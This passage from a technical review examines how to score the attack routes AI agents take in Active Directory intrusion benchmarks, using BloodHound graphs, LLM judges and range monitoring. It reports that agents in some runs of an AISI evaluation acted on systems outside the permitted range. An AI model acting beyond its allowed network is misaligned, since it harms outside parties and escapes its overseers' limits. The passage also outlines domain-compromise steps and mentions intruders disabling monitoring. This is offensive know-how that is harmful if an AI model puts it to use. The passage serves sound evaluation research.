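In 12 of the cases, the agent needed a step that was missing from the graph's edges, and it found a path in 10 of them. For example, a service account might have a password weak enough to crack. Ariadne stores this as a property of the account, so a query that only follows edges can't use it, but an agent that reads the property can infer the step. Ariadne's checker accepts an inferred step if the property justifies it. This is useful in a reference graph because it gives agents credit for some steps that BloodHound would miss.

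We can learn little about current agents from these results, because both models date from 2024 and far more capable ones have replaced them. GPT-4o got all 11 of its scored runs right, but Crepco excluded 15 other attempts because of credit and rate-limit errors and warns against treating the 100% as a reliable success rate. If those errors were more common in long runs, the scored runs would have been the easier ones. GPT-4o-mini completed all 26 of its runs and got 20 right.

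The agents also had help that an intruder wouldn't have. Before answering, each agent had to submit its path to a verifier, which identified the first hop that didn't work so the agent could fix the path. The agent solved 33% of the cases that needed an inferred step before Crepco added this requirement, and 83% afterwards. On a live network, an agent usually has to try a step to find out whether it works, which takes time and can set off an alarm.

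The verifier doesn't check whether a path is the shortest, so it can't directly explain the perfect score for length. But if a starting account has only one path to the goal, any correct answer is also the shortest, and Crepco's summary doesn't report how many accounts had more than one. Path length also can't distinguish the two models, because every path got a perfect score.

Crepco describes the 12 cases as ones that BloodHound's standard query can't solve, but whether it can depends on which edges the query includes. The cases involve four kinds of inferred step, and SpecterOps' current list of traversable edges covers at least two of these, a misconfigured certificate template and a computer that Active Directory trusts to act on behalf of other users. An evaluator should therefore record the BloodHound version and edge types used for a reference graph, since an update could change the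 shortest path even if the network stays the same.

### GOAD and its published routes

In Ariadne, the benchmark's rules determine which edges work, but on a range with real machines, the graph may be wrong. The best-known public range for Active Directory is Game of Active Directory (GOAD), from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. The full version has five Windows machines in three domains. The *GOAD* documentation warns that it will be "too easy" as a challenge because it has so many vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities make it interesting for scoring routes because they give an agent a real choice of routes.

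GOAD's developers publish diagrams of its machines and of routes for compromising them. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) judged these diagrams unsuitable as a baseline. The diagrams don't include every possible route because GOAD's developers keep adding vulnerabilities.

Happe and Cito tested a system in which OpenAI's o1 planned the attack and GPT-4o issued the commands. They had three security experts review the logs instead of comparing the system's route with a graph. The experts recorded which accounts the system had taken over and which promising leads it had found but not followed. This method gives some information about the system's choices without a complete graph, but it can't show how far the route was from the best one.

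GOAD also has conditions that a fixed diagram doesn't show. It simulates users whose network activity an intruder can intercept, so some attacks depend on what those users do. Happe and Cito point out that some exploits succeed only occasionally and may crash the target, and that a password guess wrong by one character can lock an account. Two agents could attempt the same edge with equal skill and get different results. Repeated runs would help an evaluator separate luck from a poor choice of route.

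The available routes also vary between installations of GOAD. *NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes a test by Horizon3.ai of NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product that it sells. The company installed the latest updates on every machine, so attacks on known software flaws no longer worked. It also hosted the range on Amazon's cloud, where some older network protocols were disabled. The company reports that NodeZero still took complete control in just over 14 minutes. For an installation like this, GOAD's diagrams could show routes that are closed as well as omit some that are open. A model may also have memorised a route from published solutions to GOAD.

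### What the NeuroSploit study measured

A more recent study tested stronger models on GOAD but didn't score their routes. dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, ran nine models inside NeuroSploit, a program that assigns tasks to the model and checks its results. The study measured:

- the share of 14 categories of attack technique that the system carried out;
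- the share of stages it completed in seven predefined attack chains;
- the share of its reported findings that were real;
- the time it took to compromise each domain;
- the amount of text the models processed;
- how often NeuroSploit's safety controls intervened.

The models covered 96% to 100% of the techniques with NeuroSploit, while three Claude Opus models without it covered 21% to 54%. The time to compromise all three domains ranged from 118 minutes for GPT-6 Astra to 182 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, both with NeuroSploit. Time is the closest of these measures to a route score, but dos Santos had no minimum to compare it with.

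High technique coverage can conflict with an efficient route. In one case study, NeuroSploit took over a domain in 12.4 minutes by mapping it, cracking a service account's password, using that account's permissions to join Domain Admins, and showing that it could copy the domain's password data. These steps cover four of the 14 technique categories, so an agent that stopped there would have reached its goal with only 29% coverage. Such a route might be excellent for an intruder, even though 29% would be a poor result for a penetration test meant to find every weakness.

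A route score would also have measured NeuroSploit's route choices more than the models', because NeuroSploit chooses which attack chain to run, prioritizing chains whose requirements it has already met. If a stage fails, it selects an alternative instead of letting the model keep trying.

The study includes a graph of attack paths, with two parallel routes to Domain Admins in one domain, but dos Santos drew it from NeuroSploit's findings. Using that graph to score route coverage in the same runs would be circular, because it contains no routes that NeuroSploit missed.

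Some details of the study need checking before anyone builds on it. The method description gives three runs per condition, which would make nine runs without NeuroSploit, but the failure analysis refers to 27. The study also places its starting account in GOAD's parent domain, whereas *Part 2*, a page of public notes on GOAD, lists the same account in a child domain. The second discrepancy would be serious for route scoring because a shortest path depends on where the intruder starts.

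### When the agent has the same map

NeuroSploit ran BloodHound near the start of its attack and used the results to decide what to try. A companion paper, *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026), proposes giving an AI agent a graph database for storing its findings and searching for routes. On a synthetic network modelled on GOAD, one query returned an eight-hop path to the goal. Dos Santos presents this as an illustration from a single run.

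If evaluators use BloodHound's shortest path as the reference, an agent can run BloodHound, ask for the shortest path and follow it. This isn't cheating, since human intruders can do the same. But a perfect score would then show that the agent could use a tool and carry out the steps, and would be weak evidence that it could plan a route itself. Evaluators should at least record whether the agent used BloodHound, and could run the test with and without it.

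### What the permissions leave out

Evaluators could avoid GOAD's outdated diagrams by running BloodHound on their own copy of the range. The resulting graph would reflect the permissions on that copy, but an intruder can also use weaknesses unrelated to permissions.

None of the Active Directory edges that SpecterOps lists represents an unpatched flaw in an ordinary program. An agent that breaks into a machine through a flawed web server would therefore reach that machine's node by a step that isn't in the graph. MulVAL and similar generators start from software flaws, so an evaluator could combine one of their graphs with BloodHound's, but the combined graph would contain the errors of both.

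Passwords in files are another gap in BloodHound graphs. Dos Santos's list of weaknesses in GOAD includes login details in scripts on shared folders, a password in an account's description and default login details on a web application. *Taming the Attack Graph* (Crandell, 2025) describes a similar problem outside Active Directory. After a SpecterOps team took over an account on the code-hosting service GitHub, it could read passwords and keys that GitHub's own scanner had found in the organisation's code. Crandell released SecretHound, an extension that adds such secrets to BloodHound, which can accept new kinds of nodes and edges. But these secrets won't necessarily appear in a shortest path, because SpecterOps limits path searches to extensions with a defined structure.

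A cost ratio above 1 shows that a step is missing from the graph, but an agent can use such a step and still score below 1. Suppose BloodHound's shortest path has five hops of equal cost, and an agent can reach the goal in two by reading an administrator's password from a shared folder. An agent that takes only those two steps scores 5/2 (2.5). An agent that takes four unnecessary steps first scores 5/6 (0.83), which looks like an ordinary good score, although its true ratio is 2/6 (0.33).

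Logins are harder to represent because they change. A HasSession edge shows that a user was logged in when BloodHound collected its data. By the time an agent reaches the computer, that user may have logged out and an administrator may have logged in. The graph would then contain a step that no longer works and lack one that does. The "last seen" time shows how old the edge is, but not whether it still works. On a range with simulated users, the evaluator can control the logins or collect the data again during each run.

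### Edges that may not work

BloodHound can also include steps that fail in practice. SpecterOps's configuration guide describes a setting in the commercial version to prevent false remote-login findings on machines that use Citrix, a remote-desktop product. A step based on an AdminTo edge can also fail, because the edge records a permission and a firewall may still stop the intruder from connecting to the computer.

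Attackers can use other edges, but only by taking more than one action. SpecterOps classes CanRDP as traversable, but in the 2019 example, User B could log in remotely and still needed higher privileges to do anything useful. An evaluator could split this edge in two or give it a higher weight.

Some BloodHound edges work but risk detection. *Not all paths are equal* advises intruders who want to avoid detection to reset an administrator's password only as a last resort. Scoring by hop count would penalise an agent that took a longer route to avoid the reset, although a careful human intruder might do the same.

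Testing each edge on the range, as AEGIS does for the exploits in its graphs, would remove many false edges. The evaluator should restore the range after each test, because a test that resets a password or adds a user to a group changes the graph.

Evaluators also need to check which accounts are marked as goals. In *Toward Human-Aware Active Directory Defense with Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Nguyen and Vu tested language models that write queries for BloodHound-style graphs. When asked for domain administrators, the original model sometimes searched for names containing "Domain Admin" instead of following nested group memberships. Such a query can miss accounts with full control of the domain, so an evaluator who used it to mark the goals could fail an agent that had already succeeded.

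### Commercial ranges with known paths

SpecterOps also sells ranges for testing AI agents. Its sales page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, advertises dozens of scenarios with "known completion paths" and says that agents don't have to follow a set method. The page quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

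Known paths would help an evaluator get started, especially with records of how long people took to complete them. But SpecterOps doesn't claim that it knows every path or that it scores agents on their choice of route. Since agents can use any method, they may find paths that the designers didn't, and Happe and Cito's objection to GOAD's diagrams would apply here too.

A complete list of routes may be unrealistic for a large network anyway. In a June 2026 post, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps (2026), refers to environments with "millions or billions of attack paths". This figure also comes from a vendor, which sells software for deciding which paths to fix first, but it is plausible because routes multiply quickly as a network grows.

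Atkinson also argues that intruders take a path that works, given which passwords they can obtain and which machines the defenders are watching, rather than the shortest one. If he is right, an agent that takes a longer, quieter route may be a better intruder than one that follows BloodHound's shortest path. Evaluators who run their own range know where its passwords and monitoring are, so they can include both in the weight of each edge.

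## How are an agent's commands matched to steps in the graph?

A grader can use a reference graph only if they can tell which of its edges the agent took. The main evidence is the agent's log, which lists its commands and their output but doesn't label them by edge.

Evaluators have tried four ways to identify which of the graph's edges an agent followed in a run. They search the output for text that a successful step would produce, ask a language model whether an action matches a step, have a language model draw a graph of the whole run, or check what has changed on the range.

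### Why the log is hard to read

Crossing one edge can take many commands. In the example network, an agent might use five to get from the mail server to the admin workstation (M-A): one to scan for the workstation, one to search the mail server for passwords, and three to try logging in with different passwords, the last of which works.

A single log entry can also cover several steps in the graph. In Incalmo, the system that Singer and colleagues built, the language model writes short programs instead of single commands, and one program can take over several machines. A grader who counted each log entry as one step would miss most of the steps in such a program.

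Agents also use different tools for the same step, and the same tool for different purposes. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, studied 1,435 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver has to find a hidden string called a flag. They tried to separate attempts that exploited the target from those that got the flag another way, such as from an exposed file. One simple detector looked for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It picked out 28.2% of the first group and 29.0% of the second, so it could hardly tell them apart. A command that prints the readable text in a program, for example, could be part of a careful analysis or could just display an exposed flag, so the grader has to know what the agent did beforehand and what the command returned.

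Failed attempts can look like successes too. An attack tool may report that it finished even though the intruder gained nothing, and a defended machine may return false information. *ATOBench* (2026) tests agents against deceptive responses in 225 matched pairs of runs, and warns that continued activity is not evidence of successful verification. A grader who reads the same false response could make the same mistake as the agent.

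These mistakes can make an agent's choices look worse than they were. Suppose the agent in the example run had tried and failed to enter the admin workstation before moving to the print server. If the grader counted that attempt as a success, the agent would appear to have passed up a step to the database with a cost of 2 and gone through the web server instead, at a cost of 8.

### Searching the output for telltale text

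Singer and colleagues searched outputs on MHBench, their benchmark for attacks that cross several machines. Its 40 networks have 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten of the networks by hand, using layouts from earlier research and public reports of real attacks, including the Equifax breach.

A program generated the other 30. It created two to four subnetworks of 7 to 15 machines, opened one subnetwork to the outside, and chose 30% of the machines on the other subnetworks as goals. It then created an attack path from the intruder's machine to each goal and gave every edge a randomly chosen weakness. A second program confirmed that each goal had a valid path.

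Each of the ten networks on which the researchers analysed failures has a handwritten reference, made up of an attack graph and a minimal sequence of commands that carries out the attack. For each command, the researchers recorded its name, parameters and output, and the machine it runs on. They then searched the agent's output for keywords from the recorded outputs, and counted a task as done if the keywords matched.

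For instance, a correct vulnerability scan prints the catalogue number of a known flaw, so an agent whose output contains that number has probably found the flaw, whichever scanner it used. This method takes little effort and doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its progress.

Singer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could reach a state without producing the keywords, and they checked the logs by hand for such cases. They also state that most of the networks have only one successful attack path. This makes keyword matching safer, because agents can vary their tools but not their route, but it also means most of MHBench can't test how well an agent chooses between routes. On a range with several routes, such as GOAD, keywords from one solution could miss the other routes entirely.

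Keywords show where an agent got to more reliably than how it got there. If the output contains records from the database in the example network, the agent has reached D, but it could have come from the web server, the admin workstation or the backup server. The MHBench references also record which machine each command runs on, so a grader who compares the machines as well as the keywords can often tell which edge the agent took.

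Under a second rule, the researchers tagged a task as irrelevant if its command's name and machine didn't appear in the reference, then checked by hand that it wasn't part of a solution they had overlooked. Without the manual check, the rule could count the use of an unusual but effective tool as irrelevant, which could inflate results such as their finding that 47% to 90% of one system's tasks were irrelevant.

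An interface like Incalmo's could make logs easier to match. Incalmo's language model plans with five kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and separate programs carry them out, so the log names the task the agent attempted. But an evaluator shouldn't adopt this interface just to make matching easier, because it also changes what the agent can do. The same model succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and on three when it wrote its own commands.

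### Asking a language model whether a step matches

A language model can recognise that two different commands do the same job, which a list of keywords often can't. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Schlör, Bohn and colleagues (2026) built the BraceGreen benchmark around an LLM judge in *Towards Knowledge Graph-Grounded Evaluation of Agentic LLMs on Cybersecurity Capture-the-Flag Challenges*.

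BraceGreen covers seven practice machines from VulnHub, a public collection, and divides the attacks on them into 112 steps, with 13 to 20 per machine. Its graphs represent attack steps as nodes, whereas ordinary attack graphs represent them as edges. The researchers took the steps from published solutions, added those the solutions had left out as too obvious, and ran every command on the live machine. This took two to three hours per machine.

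Each step has a goal, a command that achieves it and an expected result. The graph also lists other tools that would work, with an average of 2.3 alternatives at each branch point. An alternative can be a series of commands that replaces a single one. Some steps are optional. On one machine, for example, the reference solution starts a login and then enters the password as a separate step. An agent can skip the password step if its tool does both at once.

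The test works through the reference solution one step at a time:

1. A program shows the agent what has happened so far.
2. The agent predicts the next command. In two other versions of the test, it predicts the goal of the next step or the result that the step should produce.
3. The judge, GPT-5.1, compares the prediction with the listed alternatives. Its instructions ask whether the prediction would achieve the same goal, uses equivalent tools and would produce similar results, and whether it covers only a fragment of the step.
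4. The judge returns a verdict, a confidence level and a short explanation.
5. If the prediction doesn't match, the agent gets feedback and can try again, up to a limit.
6. The program gives the agent the correct answer and moves on to the next step.

The baseline agent, which also ran on GPT-5.1, scored 0.72 for goals, 0.62 for results and 0.60 for commands. It didn't complete any of the seven machines, which is unsurprising with scores at this level. An agent with an independent 60% chance of getting each step right would get all 16 steps of an average machine right about 0.03% of the time.

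Schlör and colleagues think the agent was better at strategy than at carrying it out, but the judge may instead accept a loosely worded goal more readily than an exact command. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers have not yet checked the judge's verdicts against human labels. They set the judge to its least random mode, so it gives nearly the same verdict every time, but those verdicts could still be wrong. Using one model as both agent and judge adds to the doubt. Milner and colleagues used judges from two model families to avoid relying on one that might favour agents from its own family.

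BraceGreen provides little evidence about how an agent chooses its route, however good the judge is. The program supplies the correct answer after every step, so the agent never has to continue from its own mistake and can't take a different route in. The graphs are also mostly single chains with alternative commands. An evaluator could use the same kind of judge on an unrestricted run, but the judge would have to choose among all the edges open to the agent at that point instead of comparing its action with one expected step.

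The list of alternatives also needs testing. Schlör and colleagues asked a language model to suggest equivalent commands. Many of its suggestions were trivial, such as swapping one program that displays a file for another, and some came with invented output and wouldn't have worked.

Experts can also disagree about where one step ends and another begins. If the agent's prediction covers only part of a step, BraceGreen prompts it for more actions until the judge can decide whether they complete the step. A grader working from a finished log needs a similar rule. Otherwise, an agent that issues many small commands will match fewer edges than one that does the same work in a few large ones.

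### How often judges agree with experts

The best direct evidence on judges' accuracy comes from Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025), in *PentestJudge*. They ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 on GOAD and graded three of its attempts to gain control of one domain. The attempts averaged 138 tool calls each. Human experts broke the task into narrow yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the agent had moved from one account to a particular server. A human expert and 13 language models then judged each requirement from the log. The models could search the log instead of reading it all at once.

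The researchers treated the human verdicts as correct. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with 85% of them. Its F1 score was 0.83, and a judge that answered at random scored 0.49. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

Agreement depended on the kind of question. The same judge scored 0.86 on whether the agent had met its objectives, the category closest to matching edges, but only 0.50 on whether it had worked discreetly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.78 on objectives and 0.88 on discretion. An evaluator who wants to score both a route and its stealth might need two judges.

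An accuracy of 85% per question is too low to score a whole route reliably. If a judge had an 85% chance of being right about each edge, and its errors were independent, it would get all four edges in the example run right only 52% of the time, and all the edges in a ten-edge run only 20% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but we can't tell by how much from three runs by one agent, judged by models from 2024 and 2025.

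Caldwell and colleagues also looked at why the judges went wrong. Some weaker models checked only a handful of tool calls, leaving over a hundred unchecked, before deciding that the agent had never attacked a forbidden account. Some stronger ones misapplied the terms and counted cracking a stolen password record as a breach of the rule against guessing passwords at a login. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the agent for scanning too little, when the requirement was only that it shouldn't repeat scans. More precise wording fixed the last two problems. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge probably wouldn't help much, because the judges mostly gave the same verdict each time.

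Milner and colleagues found closer agreement when they gave their judges an ordered list of actions and responses. Security researchers re-judged a 10% sample without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an agent had genuinely exploited its target and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had recovered the flag from the target without a demonstrated exploit. These figures are for whole attempts, so they don't measure how often the judges matched individual steps correctly.

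### Drawing a graph from the log

A grader can also have a language model turn the log into a graph, then compare that graph with the reference graph. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe G-CTR, a system that does the first step. They use its graphs to advise an agent during an attack, but a grader could use the same method afterwards.

The language model reads the log and lists the things that seem important, such as addresses, services and weaknesses, with the number of the message each came from. These become nodes, and the model adds edges to show how the attack could progress. A limit on the number of nodes discourages invented ones. For logs of 200 messages or more, the limit is 3.5% to 5% of the number of messages, and no graph can have more than 25 nodes.

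A program then tidies the result by joining any disconnected starting points to the first node, ignoring paths that loop, and repeatedly removing end nodes that have no weakness. It also adds an artificial end node after each weakness because the system's later calculations require one.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested five models on logs from five real security exercises. They report that the models' graphs had 6 to 15 nodes and matched 70% to 90% of the nodes in experts' graphs, although their detailed comparison also includes graphs of 4 and 5 nodes. The models typically finished in under a minute, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes.

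Several of these features would cause trouble in grading. The artificial edges correspond to nothing the agent did, so the grader would have to remove them. Deleting end nodes that have no weakness could remove dead ends that the grader needs. Some graphs also left out the agent's trial and error, which made the agent look more direct than it was. The models produce a different graph each time they process the same log, so the same run could get different scores.

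Agreement on nodes is also weaker evidence than agreement on edges, because an edge can match only if both of its nodes do. Suppose an expert draws a chain of ten nodes and the model finds eight of them. If the two missing nodes are inside the chain and not next to each other, four of the nine edges are missing a node, so at most five (56%) can match even though 80% of the nodes do.

A graph can even have every node right and show the wrong route. Suppose an agent in the example network takes over the mail server, the admin workstation and the web server, then reaches the database from the web server. If the model draws the last edge from the admin workstation instead, the graph still contains the same five machines:

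| | Last edge | Cost of all steps | Cost of completed route | Cost ratio for completed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | W-D | 11 | 8 | 5/8 (0.63) |
| What the model drew | A-D | 7 | 5 | 5/5 (1) |

Language models seem to be worse at identifying the links between an attack's steps than the steps themselves. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 AI systems could reconstruct attacks from defenders' logs, which averaged 531,000 characters per case. The system that was best at identifying steps, regardless of order, scored 0.77, but it scored 0.62 when the order and causes of the steps also had to be right. The other systems' scores fell too. In one example, a program had opened a command shell, which then ran two other programs. One system found these programs but linked the first directly to one of the two that the shell had run, and linked those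 two to each other.

An LLM judge produced these scores, so they share some of BraceGreen's uncertainty. Defenders' logs are also harder to interpret than an agent's own log, because they include everything else that happened on the machines. The gap between steps and links might be smaller for an agent's log, but a grader shouldn't assume so without checking the links.

### Checking the range itself

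The evaluators control the range, so they can look at the machines instead of inferring what happened from the agent's log. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) pairs every step in an attack scenario with a signal that shows whether it worked, such as the intruder's software being active on a particular machine or running with administrator rights. A language model still decides whether the step is complete, using this evidence from the range.

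*Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025) uses fixed checks, partly because LLM judges are biased and partly because agents reach the same objective in different ways. One check runs in a separate session and looks for the intended effect, such as a missing file. A second runs in the agent's own session after the agent finishes, since some changes are visible only there. A third triggers anything the agent has set up to act later, to see whether it works.

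Before the run, an evaluator applying this to an attack graph would choose an observable sign for each node, such as a new login or a program running with higher privileges. A monitoring program would then record when each sign appeared. This avoids most of the problems with logs, because the sign doesn't depend on which tool the agent used or how many commands it took, and a failed attempt doesn't produce it.

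The checks need to run throughout the attack, because an agent can gain a foothold and lose it before the end. The evaluator should also keep the records where the agent can't reach them, because intruders sometimes turn off monitoring. One of the last steps in an *Autonomous Adversary* scenario is to turn it back on.

Like keywords, a change of state shows which node the agent reached but may not show which edge it took. A new foothold on the database looks much the same whether the agent came from the web server or the admin workstation. Network connection records can usually identify the edge, because they show which machine opened the connection just before the foothold appeared. If the agent passed its traffic through several machines, the grader has to trace the connection back through each one.

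Some steps, such as learning a password, leave no useful trace on the range. The machine's records may show that the agent opened the file containing the password, but not that the agent received the part with the password in it, or that it recognised the password. The agent's log is better evidence for such steps, especially if the agent later uses the password.

It is therefore probably most reliable to combine methods, using the state of the range to confirm footholds and privileges, connection records to confirm where the agent came from, and a judge to read the log for steps that only involve gaining information. The evaluator can then have people label the edges in a sample of runs and report how often the combined method agrees with them. Neither the G-CTR nor the PentestJudge study reports that figure.

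### When a successful step matches nothing

Because reference graphs are incomplete, even good matching will leave some successful steps without an edge. The grader can't credit every unmatched step that appears successful, or false successes will get into the score.

The evaluator should first check whether the step itself is new. An agent that uses an unfamiliar tool to get from the mail server to the admin workstation has still taken M-A, so the evaluator only needs to add the tool to that edge's list of alternatives.

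If the step is new, the evaluator should replay it by restoring the range to its state just before the step, running the agent's commands again, and checking the range for the result. Some exploits work only occasionally, so one failed replay isn't enough to reject the step. If repeated replays fail, the evaluator should record the step as unconfirmed and leave it out of the graph.

Replaying a step can show that it is possible without showing that the agent took it. Chen and colleagues built a system that reconstructs an attack from logs, repeats the steps in an isolated environment, and revises any that fail or don't fit the evidence. Its best score for order and causes was 0.65, compared with 0.63 for the best system without replay. The small improvement makes sense because a mistaken reconstruction can also consist of steps that work. The grader therefore needs both a successful replay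 and evidence from the original run.

A step that passes and stays inside the permitted network belongs in the reference graph, with its requirements and a cost. Milner and colleagues handle new attack techniques similarly. An action that matches nothing on their list becomes a candidate, and they add it after a person has verified it.

Adding an edge can change the scores of agents that never used it. Suppose an agent gets into the admin workstation directly from the starting machine, and the evaluator adds that edge with a cost of 1. The lowest-cost route to the database then falls from 5 to 3 (S-A, A-D). The cost ratio of an agent that took the best route through the mail server falls from 1 to 3/5 (0.6), and the ratio for everything the agent did in the example run falls from 5/12 (0.42) to 3/12 (0.25). The evaluator has to rescore every earlier run and publish the graph's version with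 the results, or scores from before and after the change won't be comparable.

A step that leaves the permitted network should not become an edge, even if it worked. In 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted on systems outside the range, using internet access that the evaluators had deliberately allowed. The evaluator should record such a step separately and confirm it from the logs rather than replay it, because replaying it against the same target could cause harm. If the agent needed that step to reach the goal, the run has no valid route through the reference graph and shouldn't get a cost ratio.

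## How far was the agent's route from the cheapest one?

The answer depends on whether the grader counts only the route the agent completed or everything it did. In the example run, the agent completed a route with a cost of 8 and spent 12 in total, while the cheapest route to the database costs 5. This gives two cost ratios:

- The route ratio is the cost of the cheapest route divided by the cost of the completed route, which is 5/8 (0.63).
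- The whole-run ratio is the cost of the cheapest route divided by the cost of the whole run, which is 5/12 (0.42).

The agent's total was 12, which is 7 more than the minimum of 5. The route it completed added 3 (8 − 5), and off-route work on the mail and print servers added 4 (12 − 8).

Very different runs can have the same whole-run ratio. Suppose a second agent takes over the mail server, the print server and the backup server, then reaches the database from the mail server through the admin workstation. Its steps also total 12 (1 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 2), so its whole-run ratio is 0.42. But it completes the cheapest route, so its route ratio is 1 and its entire excess of 7 is off-route work.

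The route ratio can also mislead on its own. Once the second agent held the backup server, it could have reached the database from there for 3 instead of 4. This better choice would have raised the whole-run ratio to 5/11 (0.45) but lowered the route ratio to 5/7 (0.71), because the completed route would then have gone through the backup server. Evaluators should therefore report both ratios.

### The measure used in robot navigation

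Researchers who test robots on finding their way around buildings have a standard measure of this kind. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of runs. For each run i, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. A failed run scores 0, however far the robot got.

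A robot has an SPL of 0.5 if it takes the shortest path in half its runs and fails in the other half, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. Readers can't tell these two robots apart unless the success rate appears next to SPL. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in a reasonably complex building that the robot had never seen, and suggested testing people to learn what counts as a good score for each set of buildings.

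To use SPL for intrusions, a grader replaces distance with cost. The distance pᵢ includes every detour, so the SPL of one successful run is its whole-run ratio, capped at 1. The example run scores 0.42. If the agent fails a second attempt, its SPL over both attempts is 0.21. Detours add less to an intruder's total than to a robot's, because a robot has to travel back from a dead end. The agent in the example run kept its earlier footholds, so it could return from the print server at zero cost.

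Anderson and colleagues also required the robot to signal that it had finished, so it got no credit for reaching the goal by chance without recognising it. Similarly, evaluators could ask an intrusion agent to hand over a particular record from the database. This would also settle when to stop scoring the route if an agent reaches the database and carries on searching.

### Do the criticisms of SPL carry over?

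*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls SPL a key metric, although navigation researchers have known its faults for years. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) listed four, all of which apply to intrusions.

Like pass-or-fail scoring, SPL gives all failed runs the same score. *Teledrive* (2024) describes a variant, SoftSPL, that replaces success or failure with a measure of progress. This can create a worse problem, because a failed run can outscore a successful one. Suppose progress means the share of the cheapest route's cost that the agent no longer has to spend. An agent that goes straight to the admin workstation and stops there has 2 of the original 5 left to spend, so it scores 0.6. The agent in the example run reached the database but scores only 0.42. It is better to report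 progress separately, for failed runs only.

SPL also varies a lot between sets of runs, because a run scores 0 whenever the agent fails. Batra and colleagues give the example of a robot that follows nearly the same path every time but sometimes stops just outside the target area. An exploit that works only occasionally would have the same effect. If an agent succeeds in half its runs, always with a whole-run ratio of 0.8, its true SPL is 0.4. With ten runs, the standard error is 0.13, so the measured score could easily be 0.3 or 0.5. A hundred runs would reduce the standard error to 0.04 but could be expensive on a live range.

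A robot can turn on the spot any number of times without lowering its SPL, because turning adds no distance. Similarly, if the grader assigns weights only to edges, an intrusion agent could run hundreds of commands that gain nothing without lowering its score. *Out of the Box* (2021) deals with this for robots by counting steps instead of distance.

The last fault is that SPL scores aren't comparable between tests whose shortest paths differ greatly in length. A detour that adds 4 reduces a perfect whole-run ratio to 5/9 (0.56) if the shortest path has length 5, but only to 50/54 (0.93) if it has length 50. Evaluators should therefore compare agents on the same networks.

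*StopWatch* (2026) raises a further objection, which is that the shortest path assumes the robot already knows where the goal is.

### Choosing a cost

Measuring routes by a different quantity can reverse their ranking. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) compared simulated robots that had to stop before turning with robots that could turn while moving. The second group finished sooner, but SPL didn't capture this advantage because it measures only distance. Yokoyama and colleagues therefore replaced the robot's distance with its time, and the shortest path with the fastest one.

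The same thing can happen on the example network. Suppose the chance of setting off an alarm is 5% for S-M, 10% for M-A, 20% for A-D, 10% each for S-W and W-D, 5% for S-B and 40% for B-D. If the risks are independent, an evaluator can multiply the chances of avoiding an alarm on each edge to get the chance for the whole route. The negative logarithm of that product is a cost that adds up edge by edge. The table gives the cost ratios of three agents that each complete one route with no off-route work.

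| Route | Effort | Effort ratio | Steps | Step ratio | Chance of no alarm | Alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server and admin workstation | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 68% | 0.55 |
| Backup server | 7 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 | 57% | 0.37 |
| Web server | 8 | 0.63 | 2 | 1 | 81% | 1 |

The agent that went through the web server comes last on effort, joint first on steps and first on avoiding alarms.

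The minimum has to be in the same units as the agent's total, so the evaluator has to recalculate it for each measure, such as steps or effort. Yokoyama and colleagues note that an earlier measure counted a robot's actions but took its baseline from the shortest path, which may not be the fastest. An evaluator who counted steps in the example network but took the minimum from the route with the least effort would use 3. The agent that went through the web server would then get an impossible score of 3/2 (1.5).

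Commands are easy to count, but some take far longer than others. In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) found that their agent could detect a simple network service, but the scan it chose took about an hour. That scan and listing the files in a folder would each count as one command. Measuring time would capture the difference, although time also depends on the speed of the model and the range.

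Token counts measure the work a model does, where tokens are the small pieces of text it reads and writes. A wordy model uses more tokens on the same route, though, and an attack graph can't show the fewest tokens a route requires. An evaluator could use the lowest total from any run so far as the baseline, but a ratio above 1 would then mean only that an agent had used fewer tokens than any earlier run.

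Difficulty and alarm risk are easier to use as edge weights, though someone has to estimate them. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a simulated attacker that needs more attempts, on average, for steps that take longer to compromise. It is probably best to fix difficulty weights before the test and report time and money separately.

### Calculating the cheapest route

If each step needs only one foothold, as in the example network, a standard method called Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest route. It repeatedly picks the machine that is cheapest to reach among those it hasn't yet processed, then checks where the intruder could go from there:

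1. From the starting machine, the mail server costs 1, the web server 2 and the backup server 4.
2. The mail server is the cheapest. From there, the admin workstation costs 3 in total and the print server 4.
3. The web server is next, at 2. It leads to the database for a total of 8.
4. The admin workstation, at 3, leads to the database for a total of 5, which replaces the 8.
5. The backup server and the print server both cost 4. The backup server leads to the database for 7, which is no improvement, and the print server leads nowhere.
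6. The database is the only machine left, so its lowest cost is 5.

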